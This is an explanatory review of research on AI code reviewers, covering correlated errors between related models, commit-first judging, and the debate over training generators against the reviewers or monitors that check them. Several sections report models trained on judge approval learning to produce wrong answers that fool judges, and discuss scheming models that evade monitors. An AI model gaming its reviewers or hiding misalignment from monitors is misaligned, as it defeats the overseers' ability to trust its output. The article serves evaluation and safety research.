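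effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

Adding more similar judges can't raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

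Kohli tried to separate difficulty from shared error by sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. But the items people disagree about may not be the ones that confuse models. In about half of the errors that all nine judges made, they saw a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks as much like a shared reading of the instructions as a shared gap in knowledge. Since the judges came from seven families, the result is evidence of blind spots that current models have in common, which a company can't avoid just by choosing a different supplier.

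### When one model checks another's work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to code review by having one model solve a problem and another judge the solution. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, but none in programming. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented table of 100 changes given earlier, 80% of all the changes are sound, as are 95% of those the reviewer passes, so the verifier gain is 15 points.

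Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and usually largest when it checked another family's. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The false-accept rate was also higher when the two models' solutions were more similar, even for pairs from different families. Among these studies, this is the most direct support for the view that related models miss the same faults, because it concerns how one model judges another's work.

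There are reasons to discount it somewhat. The cross-family figure averages over many solvers, so a strong model is often checking weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes than the strong model itself does. The family labels are also imperfect. The study's DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model, so some pairs labeled as different families share most of their ancestry. That should make the gap between related and unrelated models look smaller than it is.

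Another possible explanation for the poor results of self-checking, from Lu and colleagues, is that the models had already checked their work, leaving little for a further check by the same model to find. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions without being asked to, whereas older models did so in 1% or 2%. Even so, a generator that checks its own work removes the faults it can recognise, and a reviewer with the same weights will probably struggle with many of those that remain. The same problem arises when a coding agent tests and revises its work before opening a pull request and the same model then reviews it.

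There is less evidence on code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared faulty programs by models and by people, and found that the models' errors were much more alike than the people's. Models also easily passed tests they had written. The researchers then took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses models to help generate its tests, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

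Running the code had not removed the blind spot, because the tests never included the inputs that would have exposed the errors. Generating more tests of the same kind doesn't help much either. Ma and colleagues estimate that if an average test exposes a fault with probability *p*, and the results of different tests have correlation *r*, the chance of detecting the fault levels off at about 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*r*) as tests are added. If *p* and *r* are both 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests would find only about 65% of faults. The same loss of independence made Kohli's nine judges equivalent to two independent ones.

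In one of their results, however, test suites generated with models missed human-written bugs much more often than model-written ones. If models were especially blind to their own kind of error, the tests should have missed more of the model-written bugs. OpenAI did find that pattern when its reviewer caught fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in people's. The tests may have done better on model-written bugs because errors that closely resemble one another can be easy to catch for a checker that knows the pattern. The LeetCode results suggest that the tests' success on model-written code was also partly overstated, because many of the errors they missed were never counted. Either way, the comparison is between models and people, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to miss errors from its own family than from another.

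### Whether shared weights add to shared data

Models from the same family usually share both training data and weights inherited from a common ancestor, and the data alone might explain why they miss the same faults. To isolate the effect of the weights, researchers would have to train models on the same data from different starting weights and compare the faults they miss, and none of the studies above did this. Kim and colleagues found extra agreement between models with the same architecture, but such models often share data as well, so this finding doesn't separate the two effects either.

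The best reason to suspect that weights matter comes from Cloud and colleagues (2025). Their student models usually picked up a teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers only when both had the same base model. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change, Δ. On any input, this shifts its output by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If a student at the starting point takes one small training step to imitate that output, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|², which is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its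 *J* is different.

The result covers only small training steps from a shared starting point, and the later experiments in the opening section also found transfer between models without one. More importantly, the mechanism requires one model to train on the other's output, and reading a pull request does not change a reviewer's weights. The result would apply if a developer trained the reviewer on the generator's code, or trained both on the outputs of one older model, but the experiments did not test whether a tendency to overlook particular bugs would pass from one model to another.

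### What another family would buy

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, estimated how much a company would gain by pairing models from different families. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false statements and counted *false agreement*, in which two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

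false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

False agreement can again be split into the amount that independent errors would produce and the amount that their covariance adds. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' judgments, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models are related does little to predict how many errors they share.

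For this comparison, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity, rather than using written verdicts. The statements being judged concerned general knowledge and language, not code. The researchers also caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written, as in code review. The family effect could therefore be larger in code review.

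Still, the formula shows why a lower correlation can help so little. If two related models each accept 20% of false statements, close to the average in the study, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they share an error on 9.8% of false statements. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2%. Improving one of the original pair so that it accepts only 15% of false statements lowers it slightly further, to 8.1%. If the model from the other family accepts 30% of false statements, shared errors rise to 10.8%, and the company would have been better off keeping the related model.

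## The case that the judging method matters more than the family

Changing a reviewer's family or improving its accuracy doesn't change its task, which is to read someone else's answer and decide whether it is right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this task is the main problem. A judge that sees a candidate answer but no correct answer to compare it with can only assess how plausible the candidate looks. Wrong answers that look right will then fool judges from any family, so switching families does little. According to Zhou, making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's does help.

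In the invoice example, a reviewer reading the code finds a login check and a working download, just as it would in a correct change. If the reviewer first had to write down how it would build the feature, it might include an ownership check and then notice that the candidate lacks one.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let *a* be the share of the generator's answers that are right, *f* the judge's false-accept rate, and *r* its false-reject rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a share *a*(1 − *r*) of all answers that are right and a share (1 − *a*)*f* that are wrong. Its pass rate therefore exceeds the generator's accuracy by

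gap = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*.

In the invented table of 100 changes, *a* is 0.8, *f* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, so the gap is 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. The reviewer passes 76 changes, although 80 are sound. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − *a*. It can therefore reach 0.80 for a generator that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time.

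This ceiling holds for judges of any family, but a small gap doesn't mean the judge works. If a generator is right 95% of the time and the judge passes everything, the gap is only 0.05 even though the judge catches no faults. In one of Zhou's tests, the generator was about 84% accurate and the gap was 0.086, yet the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

A different limit applies to a judge that works out its own answer independently and accepts the candidate only if the two match. A wrong candidate then gets through only if the judge has made the same mistake. The false-accept rate can therefore be no higher than the judge's own error rate:

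*f* ≤ 1 − *s*,

where *s* is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. A judge that solves 93% of those problems can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. Nothing comparable limits a judge that starts from the candidate, which could accept all of them.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou tested the argument on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. In each round of *self-play*, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers it had rejected, and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely. Zhou did three runs of two rounds each, with a different random seed for each run.

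Zhou measured real accuracy on 1,319 other problems, checking the model's final answers against a key that neither the generator nor the judge saw and that training never used. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final gap between them, about 0.735, is close to the ceiling of 0.79. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and training algorithm, the gap hardly moved and accuracy rose by about three points. The gap therefore grew because training rewarded the judge's approval, not because of the algorithm.

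However, roughly 70% of the final gap existed before training. The untrained model already accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, which made the gap 0.51, and self-play added about 0.23.

The rest does look like evasion. Zhou had an unchanged copy of the original judge read wrong answers from before and after self-play, on a sample of 128 problems. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the share the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. With Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The judge was the same each time, so the answers must have changed.

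Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by suppressing its step-by-step reasoning. When the models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap shrank to between 0.086 and 0.125. Coding agents normally reason at length before submitting anything, so the main result is most relevant to tasks they still often fail.

### Judges from other families

Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted on the full test set in the most conservative of the three runs.

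| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the generator) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Google's Gemma accepted more wrong answers than the generator's own model did, both before and after self-play. Llama accepted the fewest, but partly because it was strict with right answers too. After self-play, it rejected about 35% of them and was only eight percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

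The increases are less favourable to Zhou's argument. The Qwen judges' rates rose by 20 to 25 points, Gemma's by 15 and Llama's by 9. Gemma's rate had less room to rise, so it is fairer to compare each increase as a share of the room remaining. That share was 46% to 73% for the Qwen judges, 65% for Gemma and 17% for Llama. Training against a Qwen judge therefore produced errors that fooled Gemma about as much as they fooled the Qwen judges, but fooled Llama much less.

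Zhou also repeated the experiment with Gemma as generator and judge, which allows a rough comparison of the two families. Before self-play, the Qwen judge accepted 65% of the Qwen generator's wrong answers and the Gemma judge accepted 76%. On the Gemma generator's wrong answers, the rates were 35% for Qwen and 54% for Gemma. Gemma was the more lenient judge in both cases, by 11 points on Qwen's answers and by 19 on its own. That eight-point difference might be a family effect, but it is small compared with the 22 to 30 points by which each judge's acceptance rate varied with which model wrote the answers. It may also be noise, because the samples differ in size and the generators made mistakes on different problems.

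In three of the five Gemma runs, self-play raised the judge's pass rate by 16 to 21 points without improving accuracy. There was no inflation in the other two, so training on a judge's approval doesn't always produce evasion, even with the same model, data and method. Zhou had the Qwen judge read the new answers from two of the three inflated runs, and the Qwen judge's false-accept rate also rose, from about 35% to 62% and 64%.

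A harder test is to change the judge that supplies the reward. When Zhou trained the Qwen generator on Llama's verdicts, the final gap on the 128-problem sample was 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the self-judged model. The 0.735 gap was not measured on that sample, so it isn't comparable. Using the other family thus reduced the gap by about a third, but much of that difference may predate training. On the full test set, the untrained generator's gap was already about 0.33 with Llama as the judge, compared with 0.51 with Qwen.

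The panel also failed, accepting 55% of the wrong answers after self-play in the run shown in the table and 65% on average over the three runs. Zhou proves that if all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, a unanimous panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges with the same error rates would. This is the covariance effect described in the previous section. Pairs of judges in Zhou's panel had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, within the range of 0.16 to 0.60 that Kohli found.

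Yet this panel failed mainly because each judge was too lenient, not because the judges were correlated. Three independent judges with the same rates would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. Rewarding the generator for unanimous approval raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

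Other researchers have also seen errors carry over between different developers' models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model trained against a Qwen judge also scored highly with larger OpenAI judges, though one of those judges had supplied the Qwen judge's training labels.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) compares families more directly. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two very small Qwen generators on GSM8K against frozen judges from several families. Judge approval rose wherever Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points for any pairing. For the smaller generator, Wang compared three judges with seven or eight billion weights by the share of remaining room they lost. The Qwen judge lost 37%, the Llama judge 67% and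 the OLMo judge 85%, so the judge from the generator's own family held up best.

Within each family, the larger judge held up better. Across all 12 pairings of generator and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to lose less of their room (a correlation of −0.69). Twelve pairings is a small sample. Both generators were also Qwen models, so a Qwen judge's strength could have outweighed a real family effect.

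These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models check other families' solutions better than their own family's. But Lu and colleagues always showed the verifier the solution before it began to reason, which is the method Zhou criticises, and nobody had trained or selected the solutions to win the verifier's approval. Family could matter for ordinary mistakes under that method, and changing the method could still matter more.

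### Wrong programs and best-of-16 selection

For a test on code, Zhou used 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the programs, this time with its reasoning on, and about 30% of them passed unit tests hidden from the judges. Each of three runs produced about 70 wrong programs. As a judge, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of these wrong programs and Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0%. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the generator's family, accepted the fewest, at 25.7%.

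All three judges accepted the same wrong program in 16.4% of cases, 2.38 times as often as if their verdicts had been independent. Independent judges would all have accepted it in only about 7% of cases, so correlation was the main reason the panel failed, unlike in mathematics. Zhou presents this as a blind spot shared across families, but two of the three judges were Qwen models, so part of the excess agreement could come from their shared family.

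Zhou left Llama out of this panel because it could not usefully tell correct programs from wrong ones. Under a strict instruction it rejected about 90% of the correct programs, and under a more balanced one it accepted 92% of the wrong ones. None of the judges ran the code, though OpenAI found that running code made its reviewer better.

Selecting among a model's programs also inflated approval, without changing any model's weights. Zhou had the small Qwen model write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the same model approved. With only one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 0.588. The judge approved about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed the hidden tests, compared with 27% when there was one program per problem.

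As with repeated rounds of revision, every extra program gave the judge another chance to make a mistake. A larger pool also contains more correct programs, but the judge can't favour them if it scores wrong programs just as highly.

When other judges chose from the same 1,920 programs, the gap was 0.378 with Qwen3-8B and 0.522 with Gemma. With Llama, it was −0.106 under the strict instruction and 0.722 under a lenient one. Changing Llama's instruction therefore changed the gap more than switching between any two judges Zhou tested under the same instruction. A judge that rejects most correct programs also produces a negative gap, so a negative gap is not necessarily a good result.

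### Making the judge answer first

In *commit-first review*, the judge must commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match. Telling a judge to solve the problem itself is not enough. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them, even though the candidate was still visible.

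The bound on independent judges helps explain the first figure. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so a verdict independent of the candidate could have been a false accept at most 7% of the time. The excess, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, means the candidate must have influenced the verdict. Zhou calculates that at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information passed from the candidate into the judge's own solution, assuming the judge wrote one as instructed. It may instead have read the candidate and agreed with it.

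The improvement extended to other families but did not require switching to one. A Llama judge that committed to an answer first accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers. When Zhou hid the candidate entirely, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of the wrong answers on the full test set and 97% of the right ones. Zhou also used this blind judge as the training reward, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The generator did not learn to fool the judge, but accuracy did not improve.

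These are large effects, but the judge had two advantages that a code reviewer might lack. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 21% as a generator, because Zhou had suppressed the generator's reasoning. So most of the mistakes the judge had to catch were on problems it could easily solve. In the Gemma experiments, the blind judge could also write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that saw the candidate could write only 256. Some of the improvement there may come from the extra computation instead of the commitment.

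Commit-first review helped less on code. For Qwen3-8B choosing among 16 programs, it reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227, and Qwen3-14B had a similar gap of 0.225. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it slightly increased the gap, from 0.588 to 0.637. Zhou first asked the judges only to sketch an algorithm, but requiring a complete runnable program gave similar results.

One likely reason is that programs are hard to match to a reference answer. A judge can compare two answers to a school mathematics problem by checking whether they give the same number, but two correct versions of the invoice download may share almost no lines. The judge has to decide which differences matter, so it must again assess the candidate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In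 its tests on summaries, the reference led a judge to object to correct sentences.

Like commit-first review, adding a critic can improve the method while keeping a related judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model. The judge's verdicts soon became less reliable, and the trained model's accuracy declined after an early peak. In another version, the model being trained also acted as a critic and earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

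The critic needed limits too, because in early trials with no word limit it learned to win almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. An additional model can help a judge find faults, but it also adds arguments that training can make more convincing.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Shortly before Zhou's study, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested giving a judge its own answer as a reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, they tried this with 11 models on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It beat ordinary step-by-step judging for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. The researchers don't expect that threshold to hold for other tasks, and they warn that a wrong reference can make a judge reject a correct answer.

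In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm a wrong reference answer can do. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the correct one of two answers, mostly to business and finance questions, and compared its choices with experts' judgments. On their measure of agreement, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. Without a reference, it scored 0.78 and 0.30, so its own answer helped on the questions it could answer but hurt on the rest. With a reference written by a person, it scored 0.83 even on the questions it could not answer.

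Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem when testing Zhou's proposal on code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the best scores became the starting point for the next round. Visible tests made up half of the score and the judge's rating made up the other half. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

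On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second were failures of this kind. Opus had found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first review, the number of these failures fell to zero in both runs. On another task, reading durations written as text, the number rose with commit-first review from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Opus's own solution to that task was wrong. In one run the final programs failed the hidden tests at exactly the same rate as Opus's solution, while their average score was 0.99. On the remaining two tasks Sonnet wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to exploit.

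Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve a task several times beforehand and checking its solutions with tests it hasn't seen. Opus solved the first task in only one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The success on the first task may have been partly luck, because in commit-first review the judge commits to one solution before scoring, and every later comparison would have used that solution even if it was wrong. The judge's ability at the particular task mattered more than its overall strength. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the first task in all three attempts, and only four of 96 programs fooled it there, even without commit-first review.

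This was a small test, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Every model was a Claude, so the test can't show what a judge from another family would have done. But it does show that changing the method can remove or worsen the problem while the family stays the same. Developers seem to rarely use commit-first review so far. Gozel examined the default settings of eight popular evaluation tools and found 24 settings to which it could apply. None used it, and nine instructed the judge to work out the problem with the candidate already in view, which Zhou found ineffective.

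Even in commit-first review, whether the two models are related can still matter. If *s* is again the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong, and *q* is the chance that the judge gives the same wrong answer when it fails too, then

*f* = (1 − *s*)*q*.

Related models may have a higher *q*. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the two models had made the same mistake. The overstatement was greater for models that shared a company or architecture with the model that supplied the key.

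Related models may also have a lower *s*. Suppose a reviewer can solve 90% of all tasks, and that when it fails on the same task as the generator, the two make the same mistake 60% of the time. If the generator's failures are independent of the reviewer's, *s* is 0.9 and the reviewer accepts 6% of the faulty programs. But if a related generator fails mostly on tasks that the reviewer also finds hard, *s* might be only 0.4, and the reviewer would accept 36%. Zhou's main experiment could hardly have detected this effect, because the generator made most of its mistakes on problems that the judge could solve.

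## The dispute over training a generator against its reviewer

In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge's approval was the reward, and by the end the judge approved almost everything. Some researchers think developers should never train a model on the verdicts of a check that the developers rely on. Others think such training can be worthwhile if developers are careful. Both sides have mostly argued about monitors for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and only part of that argument applies to code review.

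### Keeping the monitor out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned, but is also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him, although it favours some training of this kind. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The post also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls such training "the most forbidden technique". His rule is that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any technique for analysing that method. Developers use those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

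Read literally, this rule would let a developer train a generator against its code reviewer, because the reviewer reads the final output. John Wentworth's stricter view would forbid this, since he objects even to rewarding outputs that look good to a judge, which is how developers normally train chat assistants. He argues that this fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to find. Mowshowitz's own reasoning arguably also rules out training against the reviewer, because a company that depends on its reviewer to find faulty code has as much reason to protect that reviewer as a researcher has to protect a tool for reading a model's thoughts.

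Bronson Schoen, another critic, thinks the central requirement is a held-out detector, one that plays no part in training. If a developer trains against a detector and it stops finding bad behaviour, the behaviour may have continued in forms the detector misses. Schoen also expects companies to treat any useful technique as harmless until someone proves otherwise, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

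### Discarding failures or training on them

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that using a detector to *validate* models, by discarding those that fail, is very different from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts his example, in which a developer has a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A developer who tries methods from the list until a model passes will therefore end up with an aligned model half the time.

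Suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, and the test is easy to game. A small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would then let it pass while still misaligned. Training will probably find that change. If it does, all 900 misaligned models pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

Bayes' rule shows where the two strategies differ:

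odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

With MacDermott's numbers, the odds are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or a 50% chance. Discarding failures leaves the second ratio (0.9/0.1) at 9, while training on an easily gamed test pushes it toward 1.

The same reasoning can be applied to code changes instead of models. In the invented table of 100 changes, 80 are sound, and the reviewer passes 72 of these along with 4 faulty ones. If the company discards each rejected change and has the generator start again, about 95% of the changes it accepts will be sound. If it trains the generator on the reviewer's approval, and the generator learns only to replace the faults the reviewer catches with faults it misses, that share falls to about 80%. Discarding also takes much less computation for code changes than for models. MacDermott's developer needs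 an average of between five and six complete training runs to get a model that passes, while the company needs about 1.3 attempts per accepted change.

The argument for discarding rejected attempts depends on the attempts being independent, but a generator that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake each time. In Zhou's test with 16 programs per problem, the extra attempts raised approval far more than correctness. A revision loop falls between discarding and training, because the reviewer's comments help the generator fix real faults but also reveal what that reviewer notices.

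The question is also easier to settle for code than for alignment, because hidden tests can often show whether a change is faulty, and no such test exists for whether a model is aligned. A developer can therefore measure the effect of training a generator against its reviewer, at least for the kinds of fault the tests cover.

### The case for training on a monitor

Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of models at Google DeepMind, points out that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he says he sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be fine and training on internals forbidden. He thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that researchers have yet to establish. His point about proxies also applies to code, since a test suite and a reviewer's verdict are both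 proxies for a correct program.

Nanda also suggests when training on a monitor might work. Training usually teaches a model the easiest way to get a higher reward. If the only way is to defeat the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. But if the model could also get the reward by doing what the developer wants, defeating the monitor only has to be harder than doing that. In the invoice example, a capable generator will probably learn to add the one missing ownership check more easily than it learns to write a version of the fault that the reviewer overlooks. If the generator doesn't know how to fix a fault, evading the reviewer may well be easier.

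*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* bases its case partly on experience. Developers already train assistants on a model's ratings of their answers, and the post considers current assistants fairly well aligned. One important exception it names is reward hacking on agentic tasks, which a model carries out by itself over many steps. Much coding work is agentic, so the record is least reassuring for the tasks most relevant to code review.

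The post also argues that instead of penalising detected misbehaviour, a developer can repair the task that allowed it, leave the offending attempts out of the training data, or train the model to follow the general principle at stake, as described by a judge. If a reviewer caught the missing ownership check, for example, the developer could add a test in which a second customer asks for the invoice. Later rewards would then depend on the test, whose result is harder to sway with argument than a reviewer's judgment.

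Bayes' rule is consistent with this view, because training can also affect the odds that a code change is sound before it is reviewed. If training on the reviewer's verdicts raised the share of sound changes from 80% to 97%, the company would do better than the 95% it gets by discarding the changes the reviewer rejects, even if the reviewer had become useless.

Steven Byrnes doubts that a developer can apply the right amount of optimisation pressure over a long period of training. If the judge is fixed and the optimisation is powerful, he expects the model to find ways to defeat the judge. If the optimisation is weak, he expects it to eventually fail to correct a model that other training keeps pulling away from good behaviour.

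### How much real improvement is enough

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns this disagreement into a single number. A *scheming* model is misaligned and hides it. The post divides the models a training process might produce into aligned models, schemers the monitor can detect at least some of the time, and schemers it can't detect. Their probabilities, *A*, *D* and *U*, add up to 1.

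Suppose training against the monitor removes every detectable schemer and does nothing else. The probability of an undetectable schemer then rises from *U* to *U*/(*A* + *U*), simply because there are fewer alternatives. The probability of an aligned model rises too. But training might also favour one of the remaining groups. The post measures this with a coefficient *R*, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers after training, divided by the same ratio without it. If *R* is above 1, training favours aligned models, and if it is below 1, training favours schemers that escape detection. The new probability of an undetectable schemer is

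*U*′ = *U* / (*U* + *RA*).

This is no higher than *U* if *U* + *RA* is at least 1. Since 1 − *U* = *A* + *D*, the condition becomes

*R* ≥ 1 + *D*/*A*.

In the post's example, the monitor flags 60% of a developer's trial models as schemers, and the developer assumes that fewer than 10% are undetectable schemers. That leaves at least 30% aligned, so *R* must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. With *R* = 1, training would raise the probability of an undetectable schemer from 10% to 25%. With *R* = 2 it would rise to 14%, and with *R* = 3 it would stay at 10%. The post's author sees little evidence that training is that reliable and so would not train. The condition also implies that the more often a monitor catches something, the more cautious the developer should be about training on it, even though many detections might seem to provide plenty of good training data.

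But this condition compares training with leaving the detectable schemers as they are, and a developer could also discard them. A commenter on the post observes that restarting training after each detection only removes the detectable schemers, provided the restarts are independent. This also gives a 25% chance of an undetectable schemer, so training is better than discarding whenever *R* is above 1. *R* can also be applied to MacDermott's example, where discarding has an *R* of 0.9, slightly below 1 because the test also throws out some aligned models, and training on the easily gamed test has an *R* of 0.1.

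For code, discarding is the natural comparison, because a reviewer that catches a fault already keeps it from being released. *R* can be calculated from Zhou's mathematics results by using individual answers in place of models. During self-play, the share of correct answers went from about 21% to about 20%, while the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to roughly 90%. That gives an *R* of about 0.7, close to the 0.65 it would have been if the judge had accepted every wrong answer and accuracy had stayed the same. Discarding would therefore have been better, at least in that experiment.

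In a reply to a critic, the post's author maintains that it is reasonable to train on detections of failures that are common and do little harm individually, since seeing the same ones again is of little use. Most bugs fit this description. The missing ownership check might also be common, but a single case could expose every customer's invoices.

### Using up a measuring instrument

Discarding models that fail the monitor also selects, to some extent, for models that it wrongly passes. Developers usually look at which earlier models scored well and try a similar training method next, so after enough rounds the best score may be partly due to the monitor's mistakes.

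Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how far selection can inflate a score. When a system picks the candidate that a panel of judges scores highest out of *K*, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

apart from any error that affects all the candidates equally. Here *v* describes how much the panel's error varies between candidates, and the bound assumes that very large errors are rare. If *v* is 1, the bound is 1.2 points for 2 candidates, 2.4 for 16 and 3.3 for 256. Selection does exploit the judges' mistakes, then, but it takes many more candidates to exploit them much further. The bound doesn't extend to training in which the generator and its judges keep changing together.

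Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, recommends limiting when researchers use some of their tests. In *Why "training against scheming" is hard* (2025), he asks for one test set that differs from the training set and a second that differs greatly from it, which researchers use only once, at the end of the project. He would hold back a third set until the model shows no scheming on the others and holds up well against deliberate attempts to provoke it.

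A fall in the number of faults a reviewer reports is some evidence that the code has improved. It becomes much weaker evidence once the generator has been trained on the reviewer's verdicts, because the generator could produce the same fall by learning to evade the reviewer. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes this as "killing a relevant measurement device", and would train on a monitor only if the developer had other trustworthy monitors unrelated to it. In a coding experiment in Zhou and Tao's *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), runs with the same median score of zero on the training monitor ended with anywhere from 9% to 94% of their programs being hacks.

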